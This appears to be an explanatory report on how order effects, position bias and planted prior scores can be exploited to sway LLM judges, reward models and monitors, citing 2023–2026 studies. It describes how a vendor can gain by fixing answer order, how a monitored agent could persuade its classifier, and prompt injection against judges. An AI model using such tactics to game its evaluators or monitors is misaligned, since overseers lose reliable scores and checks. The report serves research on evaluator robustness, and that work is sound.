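# Exploiting anchoring and order effects to manipulate AI evaluators and monitors

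## What AI judges and monitors read, and who controls it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now evaluate much of what other language models produce. They grade answers, rank competing systems, supply scores used in training, and check what software agents are about to do. Developers turned to them because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures often miss coherence and creativity, as Li, Dong and colleagues noted in *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024). Those measures mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference text.

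An AI judge or monitor bases its verdict on text, and anything in that text can affect the verdict. This includes things unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its position on the page, a score left over from an earlier round, or the verdict on the previous item. Some of these are there by accident, while others are controlled by a person or another model that would benefit from a particular verdict.

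### Judges, reward models and monitors

An LLM judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of several. Suppose a company has two versions of a customer-service chatbot. It sends the same question to both, puts the two replies into a prompt with instructions about what makes a good reply, and the judge returns a letter for the winner. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general case as

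R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the item or items under evaluation, C holds the instructions, criteria, worked examples and any history of the interaction, P_θ is the function that a model with parameters θ computes, and R is the score, label or ranking that comes out. The model itself receives no such tidy division. X and C reach it as one stretch of text, the context. Ideally R would depend on X and on the parts of C that state the task, and on nothing else.

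A reward model is a model whose scores developers use to train another model. A person reads two explanations of the tides and prefers the first; the developers adjust the reward model until it gives the first explanation the higher score, and repeat this over many such pairs. The finished reward model then scores new answers from a chatbot in training, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The most common design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

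P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

so equal scores imply even odds, and a lead of one point implies a 73% chance that a person would prefer A. The training data come in pairs, but the finished model scores each answer alone and returns a bare number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this type discriminative and contrasts it with generative reward models, which also write out a critique. A generative reward model is in practice an LLM judge whose verdicts feed a training run.

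A monitor is a model that reads another model's actions or text and reports how risky they look. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its "auto mode", a second model checks the riskier commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of what the check should stop. A user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent issues a command that deletes branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

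Companies have made different choices about how much a monitor should read. Anthropic's auto mode classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own prose, because an agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to approve something it shouldn't, and the results that tools return, because web pages and files can contain hostile text. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when the engineers put the prose and tool results back in. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

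OpenAI gives its monitors more to read. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is above a set capability level. The argument for reading everything is that steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. For this reason, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a whole run and can pause it. Both companies' positions are reasonable, because a longer record contains more evidence but also more text that the monitored agent wrote or caused.

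### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric grading

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time. An early and much-copied prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, compare the answer with a reference where one exists, and return a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers and picks one. This has the drawback that one answer has to come first, but it suits small differences, since it is easier to say which of two summaries reads better than to decide whether one deserves a 7 or an 8.

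Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs can give different results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to prefer A when it sees them together. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The format therefore affects a judge's scores and preferences even when no one is trying to influence them.

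Rubric grading adds a written list of scores or criteria that the judge must apply. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 0 to 5 in six bands, from "unacceptable" to "excellent", with 4.0 as the mark for acceptance. The judge usually sees a single answer, but order can still affect the score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) observe that a judge with a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and they found that scores shift with the order of the score options and of the criteria.

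To reduce costs, operators often put many items into one context so that the instructions need to appear only once. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had judges read 30 research proposals in a single context and accept or reject each in turn. For every proposal after the first, each judge therefore had its earlier verdicts in context.

### Anchors, order effects, assimilation and contrast

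The vocabulary for these influences comes from psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In the same sense, an anchor for an AI judge is a number, label or claim in the context that pulls the judgment towards itself without being evidence. A score from an earlier, competent reviewer is evidence, and a judge may be right to take some account of it. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore drew their prior scores at random, so that the scores carried no information about the answers. Because the judges had no way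 of knowing this, a shift towards such a score shows that the second judgment was not independent of the first, but does not necessarily show bad reasoning.

An order effect is a change in a verdict that comes only from the sequence in which the material is read. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people work out the first few steps and extrapolate too little from there. The early products serve as an anchor, so the result can be called both an order effect and an anchoring effect. Among LLM judges, the most familiar order effect is position bias, a tendency to favour whatever is in a particular place, such as first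 or last.

Assimilation and contrast are the two directions in which earlier items can move a later judgment. A teacher marks five weak essays and then an average one. If the average essay gets a lower mark than it would have got alone, the teacher has assimilated it to the others; if it gets a higher mark, that is contrast. Li and Ding's statistical model makes the difference a matter of sign. Reduced to its core, it reads

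P(accept) = σ(θ + βy)

where θ is the quality of the proposal, y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it did not, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A positive β means assimilation and a negative β means contrast. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of their three judges, accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. A little of that gap is arithmetic, since a fixed slate has fewer good proposals left once one of them has gone by, but with 30 proposals this could explain at most about 3.4 points. When Li and Ding fitted the model, which allows for the quality of each proposal, β came out negative for all three judges.

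Using these terms for models should not imply that the human explanation also applies. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Kapetanovic and colleagues claim only "functional analogs" of human biases, and their results fit the human account unevenly. In one creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores when a prior score was present, but it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. In a summarising test, the size of the number did matter. Li and Ding offer their equation as a working model that predicts verdicts, and make no claim about what happens inside the judge. The difference between people and models matters in practice because a person cannot choose to forget a number, but an engineer can delete it from a model's context or start a new context for every item. Temkit (2026) recommends starting a new context in *AMEL*,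 after finding that earlier verdicts in a conversation shift later ones.

### When a bias becomes an exploit

A bias is a consistent shift in an evaluator's verdicts caused by something that should not affect them. It becomes an exploit when someone with an interest in the verdict controls the input that triggers it. For example, a judge may favor the answer listed first. If a benchmark's operator randomizes the order of each pair, this bias adds error but gives no competitor a systematic advantage. But a vendor that runs the comparison with the same judge and always lists its own model's answer first benefits from the bias in every pair.

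Controlling what a judge reads is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the direction of the judge's bias, which varies between models. Among the judges that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score option too often, Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. An arrangement that helps with one judge may therefore hurt with another, but anyone who can query a judge repeatedly can find out which way it is biased. Training can exploit a bias without anyone intending it. If some feature of an answer raises the reward model's score, training will tend to strengthen that feature, whether or not a developer has noticed it.

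The same parties tend to control the same parts of an AI judge's or monitor's input across systems, though the details depend on how each system is built.

| Part of the context | Example | Who can usually set it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate text | An answer to a test question; an agent's commands and explanations | The author of the answer; for a monitor, the agent under watch |
| Order of candidates | Which of two answers comes first | The benchmark's operator; nobody on purpose, where software keeps the order of arrival |
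| Earlier items and verdicts | Twenty answers, already marked, in the same conversation | The operator, through the order and size of batches; for a monitor that reads whole runs, the agent, through its earlier actions |
| Metadata | A prior score, an attempt number | Usually nobody on purpose; the author, where the system copies in fields that the author filled in |
| Rubric | The wording and order of the score descriptions | The operator, or a model that the operator asks to write it |
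| Choice of comparison | The baseline model, against whose answers a benchmark compares all others | The operator |

The operator of an evaluation controls more of what an AI judge reads than anyone else. It chooses the order, the batches, the rubric and the baseline model, while a benchmark participant usually controls only its own answers. (Some papers call the baseline model an "anchor", which is unrelated to anchoring bias.) An operator may also have a motive to manipulate the ranking, because its own product may be in it.

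Of the things a judge reads, metadata is the most likely to be there without anyone having decided to include it. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe how an old score can reach a new judgment as a tag on a revised answer, as a label passed between pipeline stages, or as the remains of a model's earlier evaluation of its own work. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), developers now often have a language model write rubrics, typically in one or a few calls under a single general-purpose prompt, and may then use the criteria as training rewards. In Claude Code, Anthropic wrote the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, and users can edit three sections that define what to trust, what to block and what to exempt.

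The first row of the table is the most worrying for monitors, because the agent being monitored produces most of what they read. Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's prose eliminates one input that the agent controls, but the agent's commands have to stay because they are what the monitor is judging.

In prompt injection, which Al Masoud and colleagues list among the attacks on judges, the text under evaluation contains an instruction to the judge, such as to select a particular answer. The attack succeeds if the judge follows it. Anchoring and order effects are a separate problem because they involve no instruction, so a filter can catch every hidden command and still miss them.

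## Placing a candidate first or last

In a pairwise comparison, one answer has to come before the other, and the order alone can decide which one wins. Researchers have measured this position bias more often than any other order effect, so it shows most clearly how much AI judges have improved since 2023.

### How order enters a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluation software typically labels the first answer shown "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B". The judge returns a letter, and the software records a win for the matching candidate. A swap test repeats the call with the answers in the opposite order. A judge that responds only to content will pick the same answer again and so return the other letter. If it returns the same letter both times, it has chosen by position rather than content.

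A simple model describes how quality and place combine. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of a candidate's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, so that 0 stands for an even contest:

log-odds of winning = q + b, when the candidate is first

log-odds of winning = q − b, when the candidate is second

Here q is the candidate's quality advantage as the judge perceives it, and b is the amount that first place adds to the candidate's log-odds of winning and second place subtracts. A judge with a negative b favours second place. Suppose a candidate should win 45% of its comparisons, which makes q about −0.2, and the judge has a b of 0.4. In first place the candidate's log-odds rise to 0.2 and it wins about 55% of the time. In second place they fall to −0.6 and it wins about 35%. The weaker candidate comes out ahead if it always goes first. If it goes first half the time,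 it wins about 45% overall, the share it should win.

The bias cannot be measured from results in a single order. If a candidate wins 55% of the time from first place, it may be slightly better and the judge fair, or slightly worse and the judge biased. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for a version of the model that also allows ties. With both orders, half the sum of the candidate's two log-odds of winning gives the quality difference q, and half their difference gives the bias b. With one order, the data determine only q + b. The statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver had already added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977.

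The same b shifts win rates much more in close contests than in lopsided ones. With b at 0.4, an evenly matched candidate wins 60% of the time from first place and 40% from second, a gap of 20 points. A candidate that would win 90% of the time without the order effect wins 93% from first and 86% from second, and one that would win 99% loses less than a point by moving from first to second. The gap is roughly 2b × p(1 − p), where p is the candidate's chance of winning without the order effect, and p(1 − p) is largest at one half. The model also fits a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. It picks the first answer whenever that answer's perceived advantage plus b is above zero, so order changes the verdict exactly when the perceived gap between the two answers is smaller than b.

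Whether two candidates count as close in quality depends on the judge. A doctor may see a large difference in quality between two medical reviews, but if the judge cannot see it, q is near zero and the order determines which one it picks.

### From the first findings to 21 judges

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, a 2023 paper by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, showed that reordering answers could by itself overturn a ranking. The researchers used ChatGPT to compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model. They could make Vicuna win on 66 of the questions by choosing the order of the answers.

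In the same year, Zheng and colleagues tested three AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the MT-Bench questions. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked each judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. The test was hard because two answers from the same model to the same question are often about equally good.

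By spring 2026, position bias varied widely between judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders, and measured how far the first position's share of wins departed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is almost perfectly balanced, and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Models from the same company could differ greatly. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 0.125.

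Norman and colleagues' figures only loosely fit their conclusion that frontier and reasoning models lean less than small, cheap ones. GPT-5.4 (0.083) leaned more than GPT-4o (0.045), which is almost two years older, while GPT-5.4-mini (0.013) leaned less than either. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-largest lean. The comparison may also be unfair to some of the newer models, because the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of seven of them, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

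Repeating a test does not expose this kind of bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, yet its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. A developer who checked only reliability would have rated it among the best judges.

A net lean can also hide unstable verdicts. A judge might pick the first answer on a tenth of all pairs regardless of content, and the second answer on another tenth. Its net lean would be zero, yet swapping the answers would change its choice on a fifth of the pairs. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted flips for 16 of the judges. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions in mathematics, coding and other fields where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench, where they also identified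 the correct answer most often. The log-odds model predicts this, since a judge that can detect a large difference has a large q, which b rarely outweighs.

### Separating order from chance

Flip rates are also flawed because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input is the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of nearly equal answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and on one reasoning question 56% did. Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials, so the figure combines chance and position bias in unknown proportions.

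Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the two. They send each original prompt to the judge twice and the version with swapped answers once. The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is simply repeated. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stay with the same answer after the swap. The excess flip rate is

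E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

or, in words, the verdicts that change with the swap minus those that change anyway.

This measure underestimates the effect of the swap. Suppose chance alone changes 10 verdicts in 100, and the swap alone would change 20. Chance restores the original verdict in about 2 of those 20, which leaves 18 changed. Chance also changes about 8 of the other 80. The researcher sees 26 changes after the swap and 10 on repetition, and reports an excess of 16 when the true effect is 20. For a judge whose verdicts almost never change by chance, the excess is accurate.

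The October 2026 study applied this measure to 15 judges on 439 questions ranging from code to role play. Each question came with two answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected in an existing dataset. The original benchmark data always put the preferred answer first, so Lukassen and colleagues put it second in half of the pairs. Seven of the judges were LLMs, two from 2024 and five from 2026, and they wrote a short explanation before the verdict. The other eight were typed decision models, a new kind of system that writes no text and returns a probability for each allowed option. At the median, a 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much per judgment as a typed decision model, so developers have a strong reason to switch. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order of the answers.

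The last column of the table below gives the change in an answer's share of wins when it moves from first place to second, separately for the better and the worse answers. A negative number means the judge favors the answer in first place. The other figures are verdicts per 100, and differences of one are due to rounding.

| Judge | Changed on repetition | Changed after swap | Excess | Effect of moving to second place (better / worse answer) |
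|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | 4 | 41 | 37 | −42 / −36 |
| GPT-4o (2024 group) | 5 | 26 | 21 | −22 / −23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 / −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 / +1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 15 | 6 | −6 / −8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 15 | 6 | −2 / +1 |
| Jev (typed) | 2 | 10 | 8 | +5 / +6 |
| Perplexity Decider (typed) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 / 0 |
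| D1 (typed) | 0 | 13 | 12 | −8 / −11 |
| Clef (typed) | 0 | 14 | 14 | +7 / +9 |
| Solar Decide (typed) | 10 | 24 | 15 | −14 / −17 |
| Kev (typed) | 0 | 19 | 19 | +7 / +16 |
| Clef Flash (typed) | 0 | 19 | 19 | +14 / +12 |
| Tev1 (typed) | 0 | 24 | 24 | +19 / +17 |

After a swap, Claude Haiku 5.5 changes 15 verdicts in 100 and Perplexity Decider changes 8, so a plain swap test would rank Haiku as more biased. But Haiku also changes 9 verdicts in 100 when the order stays the same, while Perplexity Decider changes none. Correcting for this by subtraction leaves 6 for Haiku and 8 for Perplexity Decider, a difference too small to rank them.

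Lukassen and colleagues report a position bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 in 100. By that rule, all eight typed decision models and both 2024 judges have a position bias, and none of the five 2026 LLM judges does. Because the rule is strict, a judge that doesn't meet it may still be biased. The intervals for Qwen3.8-27B (2 to 10) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (2 to 9) are consistent with a moderate effect. The interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash is −1 to 3, which is much stronger evidence that order hardly affects its judgments.

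The last column matters most to someone who wants to exploit the order. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, a better answer lost 42 points when it moved from first to second place. With the 2026 LLM judges, it lost between 0 and 6. With Tev1, a better answer does better in second place. Swapping the answers changes 8 in 100 of Perplexity Decider's verdicts, but the gains and losses cancel out, so a vendor gains nothing on average by always taking the same place with such a judge. The log-odds model does not capture this because it uses a single b for all pairs, while b for Perplexity Decider seems to be positive on some pairs and negative on others.

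Typed decision models return a probability with each verdict, and close calls flipped most often. In pooled results from nine of the study's twelve bias tests, including the swap, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. Many effects changed only the probability; in the position test, the median model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts. Such shifts do no harm when software records only the winner, but they change the result when it uses the probability as a score.

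The way software breaks ties can add to a model's own order bias. When Tev1, D1 and Solar Decide gave both answers exactly equal probability, the interface always named the answer shown first as the choice. Tev1 produced such ties on 414 of its 15,195 requests. Lukassen and colleagues discarded these verdicts, but an operator who reads only the named option would count them as wins for the first answer.

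### Has position bias almost gone?

Lukassen and colleagues conclude from these results that position bias has almost disappeared from the LLM judges of 2026. Other work from the same year gives reasons for caution, although much of it tested slightly older models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most striking case. It had a mild lean of 0.041 in the MT-Bench comparison of 21 judges. Zhang and colleagues gave it pairs of news summaries from the SummEval collection, in both orders, and asked for a single-letter answer. Its verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of these, the summary shown first both times in one, and had a mixed pattern in the other 113. The fitted bias corresponds to a b of about −4.7. If that figure is right, a summary that an unbiased judge would choose 90% of the time would win only about 8% of the time when shown first.

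The two studies used different texts and different prompts, and either could explain the contrast. Summaries of the same article may be harder to tell apart than chat answers. Requiring only a letter as the answer may also matter. The judges in the October study wrote an explanation first, whereas the models with the bias were the typed decision models, which cannot write one. Lukassen and colleagues list the missing explanation among the possible causes, along with the models' special training, the format of the request and how the software reads the verdict, but say their design cannot separate these.

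The same judge can also look unbiased in one study and heavily biased in another. On SummEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost indifferent to order (b of about −0.2). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested it on much longer texts, and it chose the same position in both orders on 62.0% of creative-writing pairs and 45.6% of medical-review pairs. The figures were 46.0% and 55.6% for GPT-5.2, and much lower for Kimi-K2.6, at 10.6% and 23.3%.

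Chen and colleagues did not repeat the prompts, so part of each figure may be chance. But a judge that tossed a fair coin for every verdict would choose the same position twice only about half the time. On creative writing, DeepSeek did so 62.0% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 78.7%, both clearly above that rate, so position must have influenced their verdicts. The judges also had little else to base their verdicts on. Averaged over models and settings, their agreement with the experts was 58% on creative writing and 50% on the medical reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning at length did not help Qwen3-32B, which was less consistent on both sets with its thinking mode on than with it off.

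More recent models were often inconsistent when judging where an advertisement should go. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at four different points in the same chatbot answer and asked eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K3, to pick the better of two versions or declare a tie. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the judges failed to give the matching verdict 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge failed 24.4% of the time. On MT-Bench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the smallest leans, at 0.004.

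This 31% is not directly comparable to the 6 points in the October study. It includes cases where the judge said "tie" in one order and chose a version in the other, and no prompts were repeated to show how much was due to chance. The versions in each pair were also hard to tell apart, since almost every word was the same. Still, readers had consistent preferences among them, so there were differences for a steadier judge to detect. When Ai and colleagues split their human data into random halves, both halves gave nearly the same overall preferences among the four positions, and people clearly disliked having the advertisement at the front.

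The claim that position bias has almost disappeared is therefore supported only for current LLM judges that explain their verdicts and compare ordinary chat answers of noticeably different quality. The studies of summaries, long documents and advertisements did not test any of the five 2026 models from the October study. Those models may show less bias on such material, but their results on chat answers cannot establish that.

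### Causes inside the model

Two parts of the usual language model design treat early and late text differently. Nearly all current models are transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens and use a mechanism called attention to let each token draw on information from others. The first part is causal attention, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. The second part is the position encoding, which tells the model where tokens are in the text. With the widely used rotary encoding, attention between two tokens tends to weaken as the distance between them grows. The second answer is closer to the end of the prompt, where the judge writes its verdict.

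Ziqi Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, traced position bias to causal attention, which generally favored content further back in the text, and rotary encoding, which favored nearby content. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Each transformer layer works on the output of the layer below, so later tokens repeatedly take in information from the earliest ones, and the influence of early text accumulates with depth. Position encoding counteracts this by weakening links between distant tokens. Which effect is stronger depends on the model and the length of the text.

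Ziqi Wang and colleagues also removed both causes without retraining the model. They let each answer attend to the other, then assigned positions by how much attention each answer received instead of by the order in the prompt, so the output no longer depends on which answer the user lists first. On pairs of answers to reasoning problems from RewardBench, a test set for judges, accuracy rose by 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases. The method changes the model's internal computation, so only people who run the model themselves can use it. Others need external methods, such as asking in both orders.

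This experiment shows that order affects the verdict through the two mechanisms, but it does not explain why one judge leans towards the first place and another towards the second. Perplexity Decider and Clef both come from Qwen3.8-27B, so the three models should share most of their architecture. Yet in the October study the original Qwen leaned slightly towards first place, Clef leaned towards second, and Perplexity Decider had no net lean. Something in the later training or in the way the software obtains a verdict must also affect the direction of the lean.

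The same model can favor the first candidate on one task and the second on another. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare school texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality, showing every pair in both orders. When GPT-5.4-mini's judgments were inconsistent across the two orders, it favored the first item 97% of the time for school texts but only 3% of the time for essays. Both Ministral models showed the same reversal. An operator who wants to use position to help a candidate therefore needs to test the judge on the task at hand, since the position that helps on one kind of text may hurt on another.

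### Whether flips on close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker use the same data to argue that developers worry too much about position bias. Most people who run pairwise comparisons want a ranking, and they usually get it by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts. In that model, a flipped verdict changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the ranking explains the data, by exactly the gap in strength between the two candidates. The gap is 0.2 for a pair that should split 55 to 45 and 2.2 for a pair that should split 90 to 10, so a wrong verdict on the second pair changes the log-likelihood eleven times as much. Position bias mainly flips verdicts on close pairs, where errors have the least effect on the log-likelihood.

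To test this, they ranked 200 school texts and 200 essays with each judge and compared the rankings with human ones. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-4B chose the same school text after a swap only 22% of the time, and only 9% of the time on the closest quarter of pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent 78% of the time and reached 0.69. GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as nano overall but reached 0.83. Its advantage was on pairs that were far apart, where it was consistent 96% of the time against nano's 90%, although it was less consistent than nano on close pairs.

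Across all judges and both sets of texts, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking quality, while consistency on close pairs correlated at only 0.25. These figures come from twelve data points, so the true correlation for close pairs could be moderate. Brocai and Becker found a similar pattern when they simulated judges that all agreed with humans on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more errors fell on far pairs, the worse the ranking became.

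The argument is sound for its purpose, but it does not cover many uses of a judge. Brocai and Becker themselves note that close pairs will matter more on leaderboards where the leading models perform almost equally well. A company choosing between two versions of its chatbot has only one pair to compare, so errors cannot average out over many comparisons. If the versions are similar, the judge's choice may depend on which one it sees first.

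The argument also holds only if nobody controls the order. The judges in this experiment saw every pair in both orders, so every text benefited equally from first place, and a flipped verdict amounted to a tie. If an operator always puts the same candidate first, b has the same sign in all of that candidate's comparisons, and adding more comparisons will not remove it. The candidate's fitted strength will be too high by b. If b is 0.4, that is about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to rank the candidate above any rival that should beat it less than 60% of the time.

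## Planted scores, labels and claimed majorities

The order of two answers has no bearing on which is better, so a judge influenced by it is making a mistake. It is harder to say when a judge is wrong to be influenced by scores, labels and vote counts, because they are often informative. For example, a teacher who learns that a colleague gave an essay 2 out of 5 has some reason to look more closely for faults.

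### A failing grade from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how a prior score affects the score a judge gives. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional answers: five each of summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and replies to factual questions. Eight judges then scored each answer, unchanged, under three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third included that notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score that the researchers drew at random from the range below the pass mark of 4.0. They ran each prompt 100 times per judge at each of four temperature settings, which control the randomness of a model's word choice, for a total of 192,000 calls.

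The table compares the version with all the metadata to the version with none.

| Judge | Change in mean score (scale 0 to 5) | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
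| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, so the change must have depended heavily on the text. Size does not predict the effect within the Llama family, where the smallest model's scores changed most. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

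The effect on acceptance depends on how many answers are close to the pass mark as well as on the shift in scores. Gemma-2-9B lowered scores by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, more than that of DeepSeek-R1, which lowered scores by 0.27 points. In a pipeline that sends failed answers back for revision, every resubmitted answer carries a failing grade, so the errors all push scores down, and an answer that would have passed as a first submission may fail as a revision.

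Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 of a point on average, while scores for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3. Kapetanovic and colleagues also checked whether scores fell merely because good answers have more room to fall than to rise. Scores fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text in which the ordinary score averaged between 3.0 and 4.5. The mean change over all 60 was −0.23, so limited room to rise cannot fully explain the drop.

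### The number or the notice around it

The third prompt differs from the first in three ways, any of which could have lowered the scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the value of the prior score mattered by measuring the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score for one piece of creative writing. On this text, the presence of the metadata mattered far more than the prior score it contained. Without metadata, the digit 5 had a probability of 0.93 and the digit 4 had 0.07. With the full metadata, the digit 4 had a probability of almost 1, with no visible difference between prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The mean score fell from 5.00 with no metadata to 4.80 with the revision notice alone and 4.36 with the full metadata.

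However, the probe looks only at the first digit of the score, so it cannot show a move from 4.2 to 4.6. The same judge also behaved differently on a summary, where its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. If that relation is roughly linear, a prior score of 1.0 led to a grade of about 3.4 and a prior score of 3.9 to about 4.2, almost the 4.25 that the summary received with no metadata. That looks like classic anchoring, while the creative-writing result looks more like a fixed penalty for work that has already failed once. When Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated the token probe on three Llama models, only the smallest showed GPT-4.1's pattern, and only faintly.

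A method from Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, could separate the ingredients. It divides a prompt into fields, runs the model on every combination of them, and credits each field with its average effect, known as its Banzhaf value:

B_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of fields, S runs over every set of fields that leaves out field i, and v(S) is the log-probability of a given output when the prompt contains the fields in S. Valencia-Clavijo used this method on estimation questions with six open models and found mostly positive anchoring effects that varied widely between models. The calculation needs eight prompts for three fields, such as a revision notice, an attempt number and a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran three of the eight. They also note that their experiment lacks a control, a matching block with an irrelevant number,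 which would show whether any number has the same effect.

### Whether a high score raises a grade

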